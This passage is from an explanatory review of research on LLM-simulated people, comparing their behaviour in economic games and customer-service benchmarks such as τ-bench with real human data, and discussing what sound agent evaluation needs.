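Teo compared whole distributions with published human data, because averages can match by accident. Suppose half of all people give 20 tokens and half give nothing, while every copy of a model gives 10. Both groups average 10 tokens, but the model doesn't behave like any of the people. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance measures this mismatch as the largest gap, at any amount, between the share of people and the share of copies who give that amount or less. It is 0 for identical distributions and 0.5 in this example. In the public goods game, the average distance was between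 0.40 and 0.52 at every model size.

In the guessing game, each model's answers clustered on one or two numbers, whereas people's answers were spread out. The largest model guessed 44.4, which is two thirds of two thirds of 100, at every temperature. A higher temperature generally widens a cluster, but it doesn't add players who reason differently. Mixing models with different settings worked better, raising a measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human 0.200. Designers who need variety should therefore vary the simulated people, rather than only changing the temperature of one.

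The models' contributions also changed differently from people's over the ten rounds. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. Yet when Teo told the largest model what the others had given on average, it adjusted its own contribution about as strongly as people do.

Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion about the later rounds. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that eight of 11 models contributed amounts close enough to people's in the first round, but none did in the last. People's contributions declined over the rounds. Ten of the 11 models missed this decline, while a simple rule, under which players give according to what others gave, reproduced it. However, in *Collective cooperation without individual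 fidelity in LLM agents*, a model selected from nine reproduced how cooperation first fell and then levelled off among people playing a prisoner's dilemma in a network, though it too understated the differences between individuals.

### Simulated customers

Simulated people are also common in tests of agents that use tools. In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer, and the agent has to handle requests such as changing a flight or returning an order by talking to the customer and editing a company's database.

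Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks, then gave the role to 31 language models. The same agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. The table shows how often some kinds of message occurred.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
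|---|---|---|
| Very short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all the details at once and to complain less. An agent tested with them gets little practice at asking for a missing order number or calming an annoyed customer. This may be partly because language models tend to overestimate how rational people are, but their training to be helpful may also contribute, since it would make any role they play more cooperative.

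Better models have not removed the gap. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMESIS* that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82.4 to 84.4 percent of the time when three leading models played the customer, compared with 63.6 percent with people. The human figure matches the one for the older GPT-5.2 agent. If Phan and colleagues reused it, some of the 20-point gap comes from the better agent. Purpose-built simulators came within 10.3 points of the human figure.

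A small average gap between results with simulated and real people can also hide errors in both directions. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks on which a GPT-4o agent had averaged a 50 percent success rate with a simulated customer. With participants in the United States, it averaged 45.2 percent. But on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time with the simulator, it succeeded only 39.0 percent of the time with people.

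Part of this pattern would probably appear even with a perfect simulator. The researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs. An agent that completes a task 20 percent of the time has a 33 percent chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks were merely difficult.

Their other results don't depend on this sorting. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9 percent of 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 24.5 percent of 45 failed conversations with people. A developer who saw only the simulations would spend too much effort on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping it handle misunderstandings. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English (39.4 versus 50.6 percent), a difference that testing with a single standard simulated customer can't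 reveal.

Participants in both studies were acting out someone else's request, so they could fail by misreading the instruction sheet. Real customers wouldn't have that problem with their own orders, so they might do better than these participants did.

Simulated people can work well in place of real ones when their role leaves little to decide. In *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025), an agent collected answers from several simulated colleagues, each with their own documents. When a person replaced one of the simulated colleagues in 100 tasks, the conversations and results were much the same. The role mainly involved looking things up and reporting them, so a person's way of deciding could make little difference.

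### From simulated training to real people

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of simulator affects the trained agent. The researchers trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model further trained on messages that real users had sent to chatbots. Then 283 people wrote texts such as blog posts with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

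| Assistant's training | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with an unfamiliar simulator trained on human messages | How often people preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original) | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| With the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| With the simulator trained on human messages | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

The role-playing simulator gave both trained assistants almost the same score, although people preferred the one trained on human messages in 57.3 percent of direct comparisons. The unfamiliar simulator did distinguish between them. Testing an agent with a simulator unlike its training partner is therefore an easy check, but it isn't sufficient, because even the unfamiliar simulator scored the role-play-trained assistant 12 points higher than the original, an improvement that people didn't notice.

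Using a larger model to role-play users didn't significantly improve the assistants in an automated test, but using a larger model trained on human messages did. Giving the role-playing simulators varied personalities also produced better assistants in that test, but Suh and colleagues didn't try those assistants with people.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) tested with real people whether training on more varied simulated customers improves an agent. Its method searches for instructions that make simulated customers behave more like real ones, for instance by answering only one question at a time. The researchers trained one agent on conversations with standard simulated customers and another on a mixture that included the more varied ones. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the success rate was 29.5 percent for the first agent and 36.4 percent for the second. The paper describes this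 7-point gain as a 23 percent improvement, which is correct in relative terms. If each agent had half of the chats, a simple test gives a p-value of about .25, so the difference could be due to chance. Comparing the agents within each task shows a larger advantage, about twice the odds of success. Actions that the customer didn't want also fell, from 18.6 to 10.2 percent.

### Can a score identify a bad simulator?

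A good realism score is not enough reason to trust a simulator, because the scoring method may miss faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested such methods in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by planting ten faults in simulated users. Some users approved broken work, some favoured one agent, and others stopped too early or pursued a different goal. Of four scoring methods adapted from earlier studies, two caught six of the faults, one caught five, and the behavioural index from the 451-person study caught none. Another of the methods almost always scored groups of users who approved broken work higher than normal groups.

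Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' set of measures caught all ten faults, but they designed it after seeing where the other measures failed, and they counted a fault as caught if the score on any one measure fell. Their measures of group behaviour missed the simulated users who stopped too early, because the normal simulated users talked for longer than real people and cutting their conversations short made them look more realistic. None of the six simulators they compared was best at all three things they measured: ranking agents as real users do, behaving like real users as a group, and keeping to an individual's goals and character.

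### What a sound test needs

Simulators can still help narrow down the choice of agents. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Simmons and colleagues plan a similar check with 100 people in *Lunar Lander*.

A study can show that an agent works with people who decide differently only if its participants differ in known ways. Before the game, researchers could measure how participants search, take risks and reason, preferably with tasks as well as questionnaires. Comparing the agent's benefit between groups takes more participants than measuring its average benefit. Suppose a study measures the average benefit with a standard error of *s*. If half of the participants are cautious and half are bold, the benefit in each half has a standard error of about 1.4*s*,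 and the difference between the halves has a standard error of 2*s*. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of participants, so measuring the difference as precisely as the average takes four times as many people. If 100 people are just enough to detect the average benefit, detecting an equally large difference between the groups takes about 400.

The same people also need to return for several sessions with the same agent. The public goods results show that a simulator can match people's behavior in the first round but no longer match it by the last. A single short session would not reveal this, nor would it show what people learn about the agent or whether they become bored or start to rely on it too much. Researchers should report results for each session and treat each person, not each game, as the independent unit.

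A score can't replace asking people about the experience. In the 451-person study, participants said that 70.6 percent of the conversations τ-bench had marked as failures were successful, and that 33 percent of those it had marked as successes were failures or only partly successful. Measures can also move in opposite directions. The agent that trained with more varied customers took fewer unwanted actions, but its conversations grew from 13.5 to 15.2 turns. Whether that is better overall depends on how much the customer minds a longer conversation.
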